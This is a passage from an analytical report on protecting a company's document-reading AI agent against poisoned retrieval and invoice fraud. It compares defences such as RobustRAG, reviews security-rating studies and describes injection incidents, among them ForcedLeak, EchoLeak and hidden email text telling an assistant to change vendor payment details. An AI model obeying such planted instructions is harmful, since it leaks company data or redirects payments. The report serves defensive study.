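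The main test was also favourable to RAGShield. From the 199 distinct claims in the registry, Patil picked the 86 because each appeared in at least two passages, so every attack contradicted something the software could find. The registry came from the same five publications as the attacked passages, and some of the "second sources" were other sections of the same publication. An insider who changed a figure before the IRS published it could have changed every copy.

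The test for false alarms used 100 general passages with no government figures, so RAGShield had nothing to verify. The test therefore gives little indication of how often the software would block a correct tax document. In tests of an attacker who knew how the system worked, 43 of 139 attempts (30.9%) got through, all because the software failed to recognise the altered number. Patil replies that such numbers would also be harder for a model to use, but that seems less likely with current models than with the very small one used to test the complete system.

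The method also needs most of the sources to be uncompromised. With k sources of equal weight, it can withstand up to (k − 1)/2 compromised ones, rounded down, or one out of three and two out of five. If half or more are compromised, the software may treat the false figure as correct and block the true one. RAGShield weights its sources by trust, however, so a compromised source with a high weight could do more damage than this formula suggests.

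A single author designed the system, the attacks and the scoring. The claim that no attacks get through depends on the experiment, but the argument about signatures does not.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a more general method than RAGShield. It compares answers instead of numbers, and some of those answers can be proved safe.

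Suppose a clerk asks how many days the furniture maker has to pay the packaging supplier, and the search returns ten passages from contracts, order confirmations and emails. An ordinary RAG system gives the model all ten together, so one planted passage can affect how the model treats the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer separately from each passage or small group of passages, so a planted passage can corrupt only one of those answers. It then combines the answers.

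If the company wants to withstand two planted passages, it should assume that they push two honest ones out of the top ten, leaving eight. Suppose six of the eight say 30 days and two say 60. Even if both planted passages say 60, the vote is six to four for 30 days. But if the honest passages split five to three, the planted ones can force a tie. The leading answer is certain to win only if:

honest votes for the leader − honest votes for the runner-up > number of planted passages

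This simple vote works when there are only a few possible answers. For longer answers, RobustRAG can count how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, then have the model write a final answer from only the common keywords.

On one set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when it was not under attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It could also guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions, whatever the planted text said. Against two known types of attack, it cut the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%. Xiang and colleagues mostly assumed one malicious passage in ten, and they acknowledge that the method needs useful passages to outnumber malicious ones.

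This works only if the passages stay separate. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three companies' models vote after reading the same passages, and concluded that isolating the passages is what makes votes independent.

Some designs combine this method with source ranking. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a system that answers from each document separately, tests every pair of answers for contradictions, and looks for a large set of documents whose answers are consistent. It uses the documents' ranking to choose between such sets. This seems a sensible use for a trust score, since a high rank isn't enough for a document to prevail if many others contradict it.

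### Tests with a single planted document

A vote should work best against an attacker who can plant only one document. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested five single-document attacks, including one they devised, on eight models that read five passages per question. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 25% to 99% of questions, depending on the attack, the model and the question set. Newer models were not reliably safer, and the range for GPT-5.5 was 29% to 91%.

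They then tested five defences on six of the models. These are the average attack success rates for the new attack, calculated from their results:

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 78.5% | 71.2% |
| Rewording the question | 66.2% | 78.8% | 56.3% |
| Telling the model to be sceptical | 46.3% | 51.3% | 42.0% |
| Filtering out inconsistent passages | 42.3% | 55.2% | 34.8% |
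| Comparing passages with the model's own knowledge | 50.0% | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| RobustRAG | 13.7% | 30.5% | 9.8% |

RobustRAG did best on all three sets of questions, but one planted document still succeeded about three times in ten on HotpotQA. Questions in that set usually need facts from more than one document, so a single genuine passage often can't answer them. That probably leaves fewer correct votes to outnumber the false one. A business would have the same problem with a question such as whether an invoice matches a contract that was later amended.

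Adding more honest passages did not help when the model read them all together. With 19 honest passages beside the planted one, the new attack succeeded on 93% of questions with one small model and 83% with another. This is good evidence for separating the passages instead of relying on the honest ones to outweigh the false one.

Under the strict scoring, an answer counted as a success for the attacker if it contained the false value, even alongside the correct one. The scoring measured only attack success, so a defence could have scored well by refusing to answer.

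RobustRAG is much less useful for a fact that appears in only one or two passages. In Patil's test of 100 altered numbers, the rebuilt version of RobustRAG missed 88. Patil says this is because an altered passage often has no others on the same topic to outvote it. The supplier's account number probably also appears in only one or two passages.

### Calling the supplier and matching the invoice

For invoices, the furniture maker can look for evidence outside the document store, for example by phoning the supplier to confirm new bank details. The clerk should call a number that was on file before the request arrived and ask the supplier to read out the new account number. If the clerk reads it out instead, a busy person at the other end may just agree.

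Calling a supplier to confirm new bank details works even if a thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox, because the thief would also need to control the supplier's telephone. But the company has to protect the phone number it has on file as carefully as the account number. Otherwise a thief could send a new phone number in March and new bank details in April, and the clerk would call the thief to confirm them.

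The amount needs a different check. Suppose the furniture maker's buyer ordered 9,200 boxes at £2 each, and the warehouse recorded that 9,200 boxes arrived. Leaving tax aside, the invoice should be for £18,400. If it is for £81,400, the software holds it. If only 8,000 boxes arrived, the company owes £16,000 until the rest are delivered. Accountants call this a three-way match, because it compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. Ordinary software can do this, and the supplier can't change the purchase order or the delivery record.

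The software should also mark each delivery as paid for, so that a second invoice for the same boxes fails. Many companies allow a small tolerance for charges such as freight. A 2% tolerance on this invoice would let through a £368 overcharge, which is harmless as an occasional error but adds up if a supplier repeats it every month.

Neither check can replace the other. If a thief copies a genuine invoice and changes only the account number, the invoice will pass the three-way match, because the boxes and the amount are right. The telephone call won't catch a supplier that bills for boxes it never sent, because the account is the supplier's own.

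Matching also creates work. If the company receives 800 invoices a month and 10% have honest mismatches that take ten minutes each to resolve, staff spend about 13 hours a month resolving them. But they know exactly what to look at, whereas a clerk inspecting an invoice because its sender has a low score has to work out what might be wrong with it.

### Claims with no second source

Many of a supplier's claims have no matching record. A supplier may say that its board meets a fire safety standard, that its costs have risen by 8%, or that it will deliver in three weeks. A laboratory could test the board, but perhaps nobody outside the firm knows its costs, and the delivery hasn't happened yet. Services are also hard to check, because they leave no warehouse record. If a consultant invoices for forty hours, the manager who ordered the work can confirm that the consultant did it, but may not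 know how long it took.

The telephone call isn't really a second source either. It reaches the same supplier by a different route, so it protects against someone impersonating the supplier but not against the supplier itself. If a dishonest employee in the supplier's finance department sent the new account number and also answers the phone, that employee will confirm the number.

Sources that look independent may have copied one another, which is a problem for RA-RAG too. A company register, a credit report and a trade directory might give the same address for a firm because they all got it from the firm. Samet raised this problem in 1975 when asking how an officer should grade a highly improbable report that a few sources confirm. In a vote between passages, someone who sends five emails with the same false claim may get five votes. The company could count one vote per sender instead, but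 it would then need a reliable record of who wrote each passage.

A company can also create false confirmation by itself. Suppose a clerk copies a thief's account number from an email into the supplier record. When the thief's invoice arrives, the software compares it with the record and finds a match. AI systems can create false confirmation faster, for example by writing a summary of the email that a later search returns as if it were separate evidence. The software should therefore store the source of each value in a record, and never count a value as confirmation of the document that supplied it.

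Checking claims doesn't remove the need to rank sources, because the company still has to decide which record to believe when two disagree. If the contract sets payment at 60 days and a later email gives 30, counting how many records support each figure is a poor way to decide, because the email might be a genuine change of terms. The company can instead rank sources separately for each kind of claim, using the purchase order for the price, the warehouse record for the quantity, and the signed contract for the payment terms until someone with authority signs an amendment.

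## Do scores predict which senders become dangerous?

A company that checks claims can use a trust score to decide whose documents to check first, but the score helps only if low-rated senders cause more trouble than high-rated ones. The constructed examples assumed that they do. Researchers have tested one ingredient of such a score, the security rating, fairly thoroughly. Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell these ratings. The firms run many separate checks on what outsiders can see of an organisation's computers and combine the results into one number, which buyers use in procurement, cyber insurance and supplier management, according to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026).

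### What a score might predict

The furniture maker could mean several things by "a dangerous supplier". Attackers might break into the supplier's systems and steal data. A thief might get into only the accounts clerk's mailbox. Someone at the supplier might decide to cheat. Or a harmful document might reach the furniture maker's AI system, from the supplier or from anybody else.

Existing data mostly cover break-ins. Companies often have to disclose a breach when customers' data leaks, and insurers record the attacks their clients claim for. A stolen mailbox may never appear in either record. If the thief only reads the clerk's email and sends one false invoice, the furniture maker loses £18,400 but the packaging supplier has no loss to claim for. Deliberate fraud by a supplier rarely counts as a breach. None of the rating studies recorded whether a harmful document reached a customer's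 AI system, which is what the furniture maker most wants to know.

### An early forecast of breaches

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast security incidents from 258 measurements of each organisation's network, all taken from outside without the organisation's help. Five measured careless configuration, such as website certificates that browsers don't trust, and one was the size of the network. The rest tracked how many of the organisation's internet addresses appeared on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning, and how long they stayed there. The team had more than 1,000 incident reports from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. They trained a model on the earlier reports and tested it on the later ones.

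At one setting, the model flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to report an incident and 10% of the others. On the largest of the three collections of reports, it forecast incidents up to a year ahead about as well as one month ahead.

These error rates are good, but the test was easier than the furniture maker's problem. The researchers drew their comparison group at random from about 2.9 million blocks of internet addresses, without using information about business sector. Many of those blocks presumably belonged to small organisations that are seldom attacked and whose incidents are seldom reported, so the model may partly have learned to tell prominent organisations from obscure ones. Network size alone predicted incidents better than the five configuration measures alone. A company choosing between two packaging firms of similar size needs a much finer distinction.

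Most of the incidents were also attacks on websites. Liu and colleagues left out deliberate misuse by insiders. Their method estimates how likely an organisation is to fall victim if somebody attacks it, and they say it does not aim to predict highly targeted attacks. They acknowledge that organisations report only some of their incidents, so the comparison group probably contained a few unreported victims. Two of the researchers worked for QuadMetrics, a security analytics company.

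### Studies by rating firms and insurers

Most of the later evidence comes from companies that sell ratings or work closely with those that do. Bitsight has published its own comparison of ratings and breaches. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan did its own analysis with Bitsight's data in *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022). Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) used Bitsight's data and insurance claims.

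Both brokers say they gave Bitsight no access to their claims data, which is reassuring. But Bitsight and Marsh McLennan announced a collaboration that included joint research, and Intelligent Insurer's *Gallagher Re picks BitSight to unlock cyber-modelling insights* describes a similar partnership with Gallagher Re. Gallagher Re also sells insurers tools and services for using scan data.

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Main result |
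|---|---|---|---|
| Bitsight | 27,458 companies over two years | 2,671 breach events | Companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have a disclosed breach as those rated 700 or higher |
| Marsh McLennan | 12,000 organisations, 2018 to 2021 | Attacks that led to an insurance claim or notification | Organisations rated 300 to 500 were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as those rated 750 or higher |
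| Gallagher Re | 62,000 companies in 67 countries | More than 1,000 material insurance claims | The worst fifth were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the best fifth |

All three studies found more incidents among companies with worse scores, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the ratios are less useful than they sound, because incidents are rare. In Marsh McLennan's study, an average of 2.35% of companies had an incident each year. The best-rated companies can't have had a higher rate than that, so the worst-rated, at 4.8 times the best-rated companies' rate, had at most about an 11% chance of an incident in a given year.

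Marsh McLennan does not describe adjusting for size or sector. Gallagher Re found that revenue was the strongest single predictor of a claim, followed by the number of internet addresses a company has. Larger firms have more computers to attack, more staff to deceive and more money to steal. When Gallagher Re added revenue, industry, location and insurance limit to the scan data, the worst fifth became 6.93 times as likely to claim as the best fifth. An earlier Gallagher presentation (2022) reported that only a small share of the scan data added predictive value.

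Gallagher Re's model was good at finding the worst companies but poor at distinguishing among the other 80%. Firms with excellent visible security made about as many claims as firms whose visible security was merely good. In the constructed score, a difference of 0.01 in the rating could determine whether staff inspected an established supplier's invoices, but these results don't support so fine a distinction.

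Gallagher Re also looked separately at claims for business email compromise, which are closer to the furniture maker's problem. The best predictors were Bitsight's scores for DKIM and SPF, two of the email checks. Gallagher Re is less confident in this finding than in its ransomware results because it had trouble classifying the claims. The claims also probably come mainly from companies that lost money, so they may be better evidence of which firms a thief can deceive than of whose mailbox he used.

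SecurityScorecard advertises a stronger relationship. Its *Applying AI Driven Methodologies to Generate More Meaningful Cybersecurity Ratings* (2024) claims that an organisation with an F grade is 13.8 times more likely to suffer a breach than one with an A. The validation described in the paper used 16,583 breaches and an equal number of non-breaches from 2019 to mid-2023. A buyer can't learn from this even split how often an F-rated supplier has a breach in an ordinary year, though it is a sensible way to train a model.

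Researchers can avoid depending on disclosure by studying an outcome that outsiders can observe. In *Risky Business*, Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019) used Bitsight's measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations to study botnet infections, in which an attacker secretly controls an organisation's computers. Jacobs worked for Bitsight. An infected computer is a sign of weak security, but many infections never lead to a false invoice.

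### How much a rating adds to size and sector

The most useful test of a rating is whether it adds to what the buyer already knows. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (Hu, Levi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 38,345 companies in health care, retail, and oil and gas. Bitsight supplied the ratings, and the breach records came from Bitsight and a public database. Over three years, 3.29% of the companies had a recorded breach.

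The researchers built three models and measured each by its AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen breached company as riskier than a randomly chosen unbreached one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Number of employees and sector | 76.5% |
| The same, plus the company's security ratings | 77.8% |
| The same, plus information about its suppliers | 78.8% |

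The ratings improved the result by 1.3 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Hu and colleagues argue that even small gains are valuable when a breach is so costly. But most of the predictive power came from two facts that the furniture maker could find without paying for a rating. The ratings also made little difference among the companies at the very top of the risk list, the ones a company with limited time would review first.

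Part of the effect of size and sector may come from differences in reporting. Hu and colleagues mention that privacy rules require US health care companies to disclose breaches, and large firms probably find it harder to keep a breach secret. The model may therefore be predicting which companies report breaches as well as which suffer them.

Ratings are also weakest for the kind of firm the furniture maker often buys from. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) explain in *Scoring the Unscorables* that scans of internet addresses miss many small and medium-sized firms, because these firms rent space from cloud providers and have no network of their own. The providers also move addresses between customers, so a scan can attribute one firm's weaknesses to another. In the 2015 study, when a city's website was on a hosting company's servers, the researchers had to use measurements of that company's whole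 network.

Sarabi and colleagues propose instead examining the software that a firm's website uses. Their crawler collected usable data from more than 95% of sites, so it could cover far more suppliers. They report that models trained on this data are highly accurate, though Karir works for SignetRisk Analytics. Website data is also only indirect evidence about the security of a firm's email, since a scan of the packaging supplier's home page can't show whether its accounts clerk uses the same password everywhere.

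### Third-party breaches and email fraud

The telecoms company Verizon analysed more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries for the 2026 edition of its annual breach report (Security Point Break, *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR*, 2026). Third parties such as suppliers were involved in 48% of them, up from 30% the year before (Expert Insights, *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents*, 2026). The 2025 figure was double the previous 15% (Security Management, *Verizon 2025 DBIR*, 2025). Clare and O’Leary’s *Managing Cyber Risk* put the share at one-third for the two years to January 2024, based on an analysis of almost 700 incidents at large US listed companies.

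These figures are a good reason to worry about suppliers in general, but they don't help a company choose between them. They give the share of breaches that involved a third party. To score suppliers, a company needs to know the share of third parties that will have a breach, which could be tiny even if every breach involved a third party. The 48% figure also benefits companies that sell protection against these breaches. SAFE Security, which contributed to the report and sells software for managing supplier risk, puts the figure at the top of *2026 Verizon DBIR*, a page promoting the report. Verizon also sells security services.

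Software vulnerabilities gave attackers their way in in 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). This is modestly encouraging for ratings, because scans can detect some unpatched software from outside. They are much less likely to detect a stolen password, which a thief typically needs to read the clerk's email.

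The best official source on email fraud is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It recorded about $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, second only to investment fraud at $8.6 billion. Victims sent most of the money by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. The true total is presumably higher, because IC3 counts only reported losses.

IC3's list of the costliest crimes has no separate entry for vendor email compromise, in which the attacker uses or imitates a supplier's email account. The $3 billion also covers other frauds, such as messages that appear to come from the victim's own chief executive. Email-security firms publish counts of vendor email compromise, but they sell the filters meant to stop it. Even a reliable count would have to separate suppliers whose accounts were compromised from those imitated through lookalike domains, because no rating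 of a supplier's security could have predicted the imitation.

### A rating applied to 2,000 suppliers

Suppose a larger company has 2,000 suppliers, and attackers will compromise 40 of them (2%) in the coming year. That is close to Marsh McLennan's incident rate, although nobody knows the rate for mailboxes. The company buys a rating that flags 90% of those 40 suppliers and 10% of the rest, the same error rates as in the 2015 study.

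| | Will be compromised | Won't be | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 196 | 232 |
| Trusted | 4 | 1,764 | 1,768 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Only 36 of the 232 flagged suppliers, about 16%, will be compromised during the year. The other 196 will not, and some may resent the extra questions. Safe suppliers outnumber those that will be compromised 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among the safe ones produces many false alarms. Four suppliers that will be compromised remain in the trusted group, where the agent processes their documents automatically.

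That rating is probably much better than any the company could buy. Gallagher Re's ratios allow a more realistic estimate. Suppose the company flags the worst fifth, 400 suppliers, and each is 3.17 times as likely to be compromised as each of the other 1,600. If p is the risk for one of the 1,600, then:

(400 × 3.17 × p) + (1,600 × p) = 40

This makes p about 1.4%. The flagged group then contains about 18 of the 40 compromised suppliers, and the trusted group the other 22. A trusted supplier is only about 30% less likely to be compromised than the average one. With the 6.93 ratio, which also uses company data, the flagged group contains 25 and the trusted group 15.

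Even these estimates rely on assumptions that favor the rating. Gallagher Re compared the worst fifth with the best fifth, and if the suppliers in between are riskier than the best, more of the 40 will be in the trusted group than estimated. The ratios are also for insurance claims, and the rating may be worse at predicting stolen mailboxes.

### Why thieves may choose trusted senders

The four missed suppliers in the first example can cause a disproportionate share of the losses because nobody reads their documents. Suppose a thief sends one false £18,400 invoice from each of the 40 compromised suppliers. Staff inspect the 36 invoices from flagged suppliers and catch nine in ten, so 3.6 succeed on average. The other four suppliers are trusted, so the agent pays all four of their invoices. A tenth of the compromised suppliers therefore cause slightly more than half of the losses. If each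 thief in a trusted account sends three invoices because nobody stopped the first, that share rises to more than three-quarters.

This calculation assumes that thieves choose their victims without regard to trust, which may be wrong. A thief who has stolen several suppliers' mailboxes can't see the furniture maker's scores, but he can read years of correspondence and see which supplier gets paid within days and which one gets questions. He would very likely use the mailbox of the supplier that gets paid quickly. He could also favour trusted suppliers when deciding whom to attack. Ratings rely on what is visible from outside, so he could run similar scans to find firms that are likely to have good ratings.

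If thieves take the rating into account, the 90% detection rate no longer holds, because it describes thieves who ignored the rating. If they shifted their efforts so that 20 of the 40 compromised suppliers were in the trusted group, the rating would catch only half of the 40.

There is little evidence that attackers prefer senders with good records, and the argument that they do rests mostly on incentives. Hu and colleagues suggest that large suppliers attract attackers because one break-in can lead to many customers, and large suppliers are also likely to have long, clean records. But breaking into a well-defended firm takes more work, and many thieves probably take whichever passwords they can get. Careless suppliers would then be compromised more often, which is the assumption behind rating them. The case for a preference seems stronger once a thief is inside a mailbox, since he has already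 done the work of getting in and the customer's trust is the most valuable thing he gains.

### What a weak ranking can still do

Advocates of scoring can reply that a ranking doesn't have to identify every case to be worth using. Suppose a full security review takes an hour per supplier, and the company doesn't have the 2,000 hours needed to review all 2,000. If it picked 232 at random, it would review about five of the 40 suppliers that will be compromised. If it used the accurate rating to pick them, it would review 36. With the more realistic rating based on scans alone, it would review 18 in 400 hours, compared with eight if it picked 400 at random.

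Reviews can also prevent some compromises, because a company that finds a weakness can ask the supplier to fix it. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* recommends that companies remove inactive accounts, write security practices into suppliers' contracts, and enforce multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

A weak ranking can also help insurers, because a small average improvement adds up across thousands of policies. Gallagher Re estimates that dropping the worst fifth of companies would have cut insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, by about 16%. The furniture maker usually can't drop a fifth of its suppliers, though, and one large fraud could cost it more than a year of well-chosen reviews would save.

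The reply also justifies using the score only to spend more time on the 232 flagged suppliers. It gives no reason to skip the telephone call when one of the other 1,768 asks to change its bank details, and the realistic rating leaves more than half of the compromised suppliers in its trusted group. A company could reasonably use a score to decide which suppliers to review first, without exempting any supplier from payment checks.

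### Data that would settle the question

Breach records don't show how well a score predicts harmful documents. To measure this, companies would have to log each document with the sender's score when it arrived, then record what happened. The log should distinguish honest mistakes, fraud by the supplier, messages from stolen accounts, forgeries from lookalike domains, and hidden instructions aimed at the AI system, because a score might predict some of these and not others. Companies should keep recording outcomes for perhaps a year, since a customer may learn of a fraud only when the real supplier complains.

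Researchers could then compare the score with simpler predictors, such as the supplier's size, the invoice's value, or whether the invoice contains new bank details. If fraud from stolen accounts were as common per document among high scorers as among low scorers, the score would be useless against it. If it were clearly rarer among high scorers, even after thieves had time to adapt, the case for scoring would be much stronger than it is now.

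The log would also depend on random checks of automatically processed documents, and one company would struggle to do enough of them alone. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 documents from its established suppliers is fraudulent, the furniture maker would have to check about 30,000 of them and find no fraud, by a standard rule of thumb. The 5% sample in the earlier example is 35 documents a month, so this would take 71 years. A thousand companies of the same size, each checking 35 documents and sharing the results, could do it in a month.

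## What a compromised trusted party can still do

A compromised trusted party is an approved supplier, employee, account or domain whose access an attacker now uses, or an approved supplier or employee who has started to act in bad faith. An attacker who takes over this access inherits the trust the company gave the original party, so most checks on the sender still pass. Even an accurate rating of a supplier does not show whether someone else is using its account.

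| Failure | Checks that still pass | What could still limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked supplier mailbox | DMARC, allowlist, past record, writing style | A call to a number already on file |
| Lapsed domain | DMARC, allowlist | Ownership checks, a signing key kept elsewhere |
| Stranger's text on a trusted platform | DMARC, domain allowlist, sender reputation | Listing single accounts, limits on where an agent can send data |
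| Compromised software connector | Valid credential, approved application | Read-only access, limits on exports |
| Insider | Identity checks, signatures, sometimes the call | Records kept by other people |

### A hijacked supplier mailbox

A thief who gets into the packaging supplier's mailbox can send the £18,400 invoice with his own account number. The message passes every check on the sender and gets 0.84 under the constructed score, which is enough for automatic processing. If the thief copied a genuine unpaid invoice, the fake invoice also passes the three-way match.

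An attacker who has taken over a mailbox can use its AI assistant to find a particular invoice. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes an attack that the email-security company staged as a test. Starting from one employee's account, the testers used Copilot, the assistant built into the mailbox, to work out who ran the company and to draft a message to the CEO in the employee's style. The CEO followed a link in the message, which gave the testers the CEO's account too.

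Copilot then listed the CEO's pending payments within seconds, including a $247,500 transfer awaiting final approval. The testers wrote to the finance team from the CEO's real mailbox, named the transfer, and asked to change the bank details. The finance team made the change and sent the money. Emailing the CEO to confirm would not have helped, because the testers had diverted the finance team's messages to themselves and could answer any questions.

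This was a single staged attack by a company that sells protection against such attacks, so its success doesn't show how often they work. The mailboxes also belonged to the company that lost the money, not to a supplier. But a thief with access to a supplier's mailbox could ask its AI assistant which customers are about to pay.

The furniture maker is unlikely to notice the break-in, because the odd sign-ins and changed mailbox settings are in the supplier's logs. It can see only a new account number, which a phone call or a payment tool that rejects unconfirmed numbers would catch.

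### A lapsed domain

Someone who registers a supplier's lapsed domain receives any email still sent to its old addresses, but can't read past correspondence as a mailbox thief could, and doesn't have any signing key the supplier kept. The new email could include a password reset from the furniture maker's supplier portal, so the company should close the portal accounts tied to a domain when it removes the domain from its list.

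ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, also relied on a lapsed domain, but used it to receive the leaked data. Agentforce lets companies build AI agents that work with their customer records. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) explains that researchers at Noma Security, which sells security for AI agents, put instructions in the description field of a public web form for potential customers. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent also followed the researchers' instructions, looking up data about sales leads and sending it to the lapsed domain. The domain was still on Salesforce's approved list, although anyone could buy it for about $5.

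The approved list therefore controlled where data could go, but not who could submit text. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison describes it as a rule about what Salesforce's interface could load. An allowlist of senders would not have helped, because the form exists to take submissions from strangers. An accurate list of destinations would have blocked this particular route for data to leave.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce had fixed it by 8 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce took back the domain and restricted its agents to sending output only to addresses on a trusted list. An agent may still obey a stranger's instructions, but the list limits the damage if it does. Because the fix is another allowlist, somebody has to keep checking who owns the domains on it. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack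 Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes the method as one attackers could have used, so ForcedLeak is evidence of a weakness, not of an actual theft.

### Strangers' text on a trusted platform

Many approved platforms exist to pass on what their users write. In January 2026, people reported a surge of spam from Zendesk, a service that companies use to answer customers. TechTarget's *News brief* explains that the spam came through the genuine Zendesk accounts of companies such as Live Nation, Capcom and Tinder, and that it often got past filters. Zendesk denied a breach and called the problem relay spam, in which outsiders send messages through someone else's badly configured system. If so, no passwords were stolen, and changing them would not have stopped the spam.

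Attackers can also use links to exploit a platform's reputation. ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'phishing pages'* describes a campaign that sent victims to a fake page through Microsoft's sign-in and Teams services. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports another that used a Microsoft sign-in redirect to deliver malware. Software that checks only the first address in such a link will find a Microsoft address.

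In October 2026, Barracuda published its analysis of an email aimed at both a person and their AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the message came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past reputation-based filters. The sender and recipient addresses were the same, so it looked like internal mail. It carried a password-protected attachment for the person to open. In case the person ignored the message, hidden text could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent.

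Infosecurity Magazine doesn't say how the attackers came to use that domain. They may have hijacked an account, forged the address or found a badly configured server, and the remedy depends on which it was. A strict DMARC policy might stop forged email but would let through email from a hijacked account. Barracuda didn't say how common the campaign was either, so the sample proves only that a harmful email can get a trusted score.

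Barracuda also described an invoice email that is closer to the furniture maker's problem. Hidden text instructed the AI system summarising the email to add an urgent task to change a vendor's payment details. Barracuda's advice includes having a person approve payments and vendor changes, whatever score the message has.

An employee's mailbox is a trusted platform, but much of its text comes from strangers. EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed only one email from an outsider. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded Microsoft's prompt injection classifier and could extract company data without the user clicking anything. The sender needed no account at the company and no history with it.

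Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft says no attacker obtained sensitive user data, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports.

Willison (2025) treats EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. A sender allowlist could have kept a stranger's email out of Copilot's searches, but it would have let in the same email from an allowlisted supplier whose account had been hijacked. Preventing Copilot from sending data out protects against both attacks.

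Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) reports only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection so far. Darktrace sells email security, so it has little reason to play down the danger. But victims may not notice an attack, because an assistant that has obeyed a hidden instruction can still produce a normal-looking summary.

As with shared email domains, the furniture maker should approve only the packaging firm's own account on such a platform. If the platform doesn't show which customer wrote a message, the furniture maker should treat it as if it came from a stranger.

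### A compromised software connector

A connector is software that passes data between two systems. It usually logs in with a token, a stored credential that replaces a password. One such product is Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent that companies can connect to their Salesforce records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that intruders used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many of these companies from 8 to 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

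The tokens were valid, and the customers had approved the connection. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The intruders searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other cloud services, so the researchers think credentials were the main target. The intruders also took tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

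As far as Larsen and colleagues report, the intruders took data but planted nothing. But a company that connects an AI system to its mailbox or file store uses similar tokens. If a token allows writing as well as reading, a thief could add a false price list to the store, and the software might give it the same trust label as everything else from that connector. A read-only token prevents this. To limit theft, the company can restrict each token to the folders the AI system needs and pause any unusually large export. It should also keep passwords out of stored documents, so that one stolen token doesn't lead to another break-in.

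### Insiders

The insider described in RAGShield, who can sign a false document with a valid key, could work for either the supplier or the furniture maker.

A phone call won't expose a dishonest clerk at the supplier if she is the one who answers it. The caller could reduce this risk by asking for someone else at the firm, such as the director who signed the contract.

A dishonest clerk at the furniture maker can do more if she maintains the supplier records, because she can replace both the stored account number and phone number. The payment tool will then accept her account number, and a colleague who calls to check will reach her accomplice. The company should therefore require a second person to approve each change, and should notify the supplier using the contact details on file before the change.

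The second approver has to check the original evidence. If he relies on the first clerk's email saying that everything is fine, an attacker with her password could have sent it. Barracuda's testers used one employee's mailbox in much the same way to get into the CEO's, so approvals from two accounts may come from one attacker.

### Why a trust score can't separate the thief from the supplier

The constructed score has this weakness, but so does a published one. TriShieldRAG, the July 2026 system in which three companies' models vote on an answer, also scores each retrieved document. Mohanty and colleagues calculate the score as follows:

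trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance is 1.0 for an approved source, 0.5 for an unknown one, and 0.1 for one labelled as poisoned. Consistency measures how much of a document's wording also appears in the other retrieved documents, and relevance measures how well the document matches the question. The system drops any document that scores below 0.35.

An approved label alone adds 0.45 to a document's score, so the system never drops a document from an approved source, even one that has nothing in common with the other documents or the question. Mohanty and colleagues present this as a guarantee for honest sources, provided that no attacker has forged the label. But a thief with access to a supplier's email account can send a fraudulent invoice without forging the label, and the system will keep it just as it would keep an honest one.

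Suppose a poisoned document has a consistency of 0.6 and a relevance of 0.9. These add 0.21 and 0.18 to its score, and its label determines the rest.

| Source label | Provenance | Added by the label | Trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.435 | Kept |
| Unknown | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.615 | Kept |
| Approved | 1.0 | 0.450 | 0.840 | Kept |

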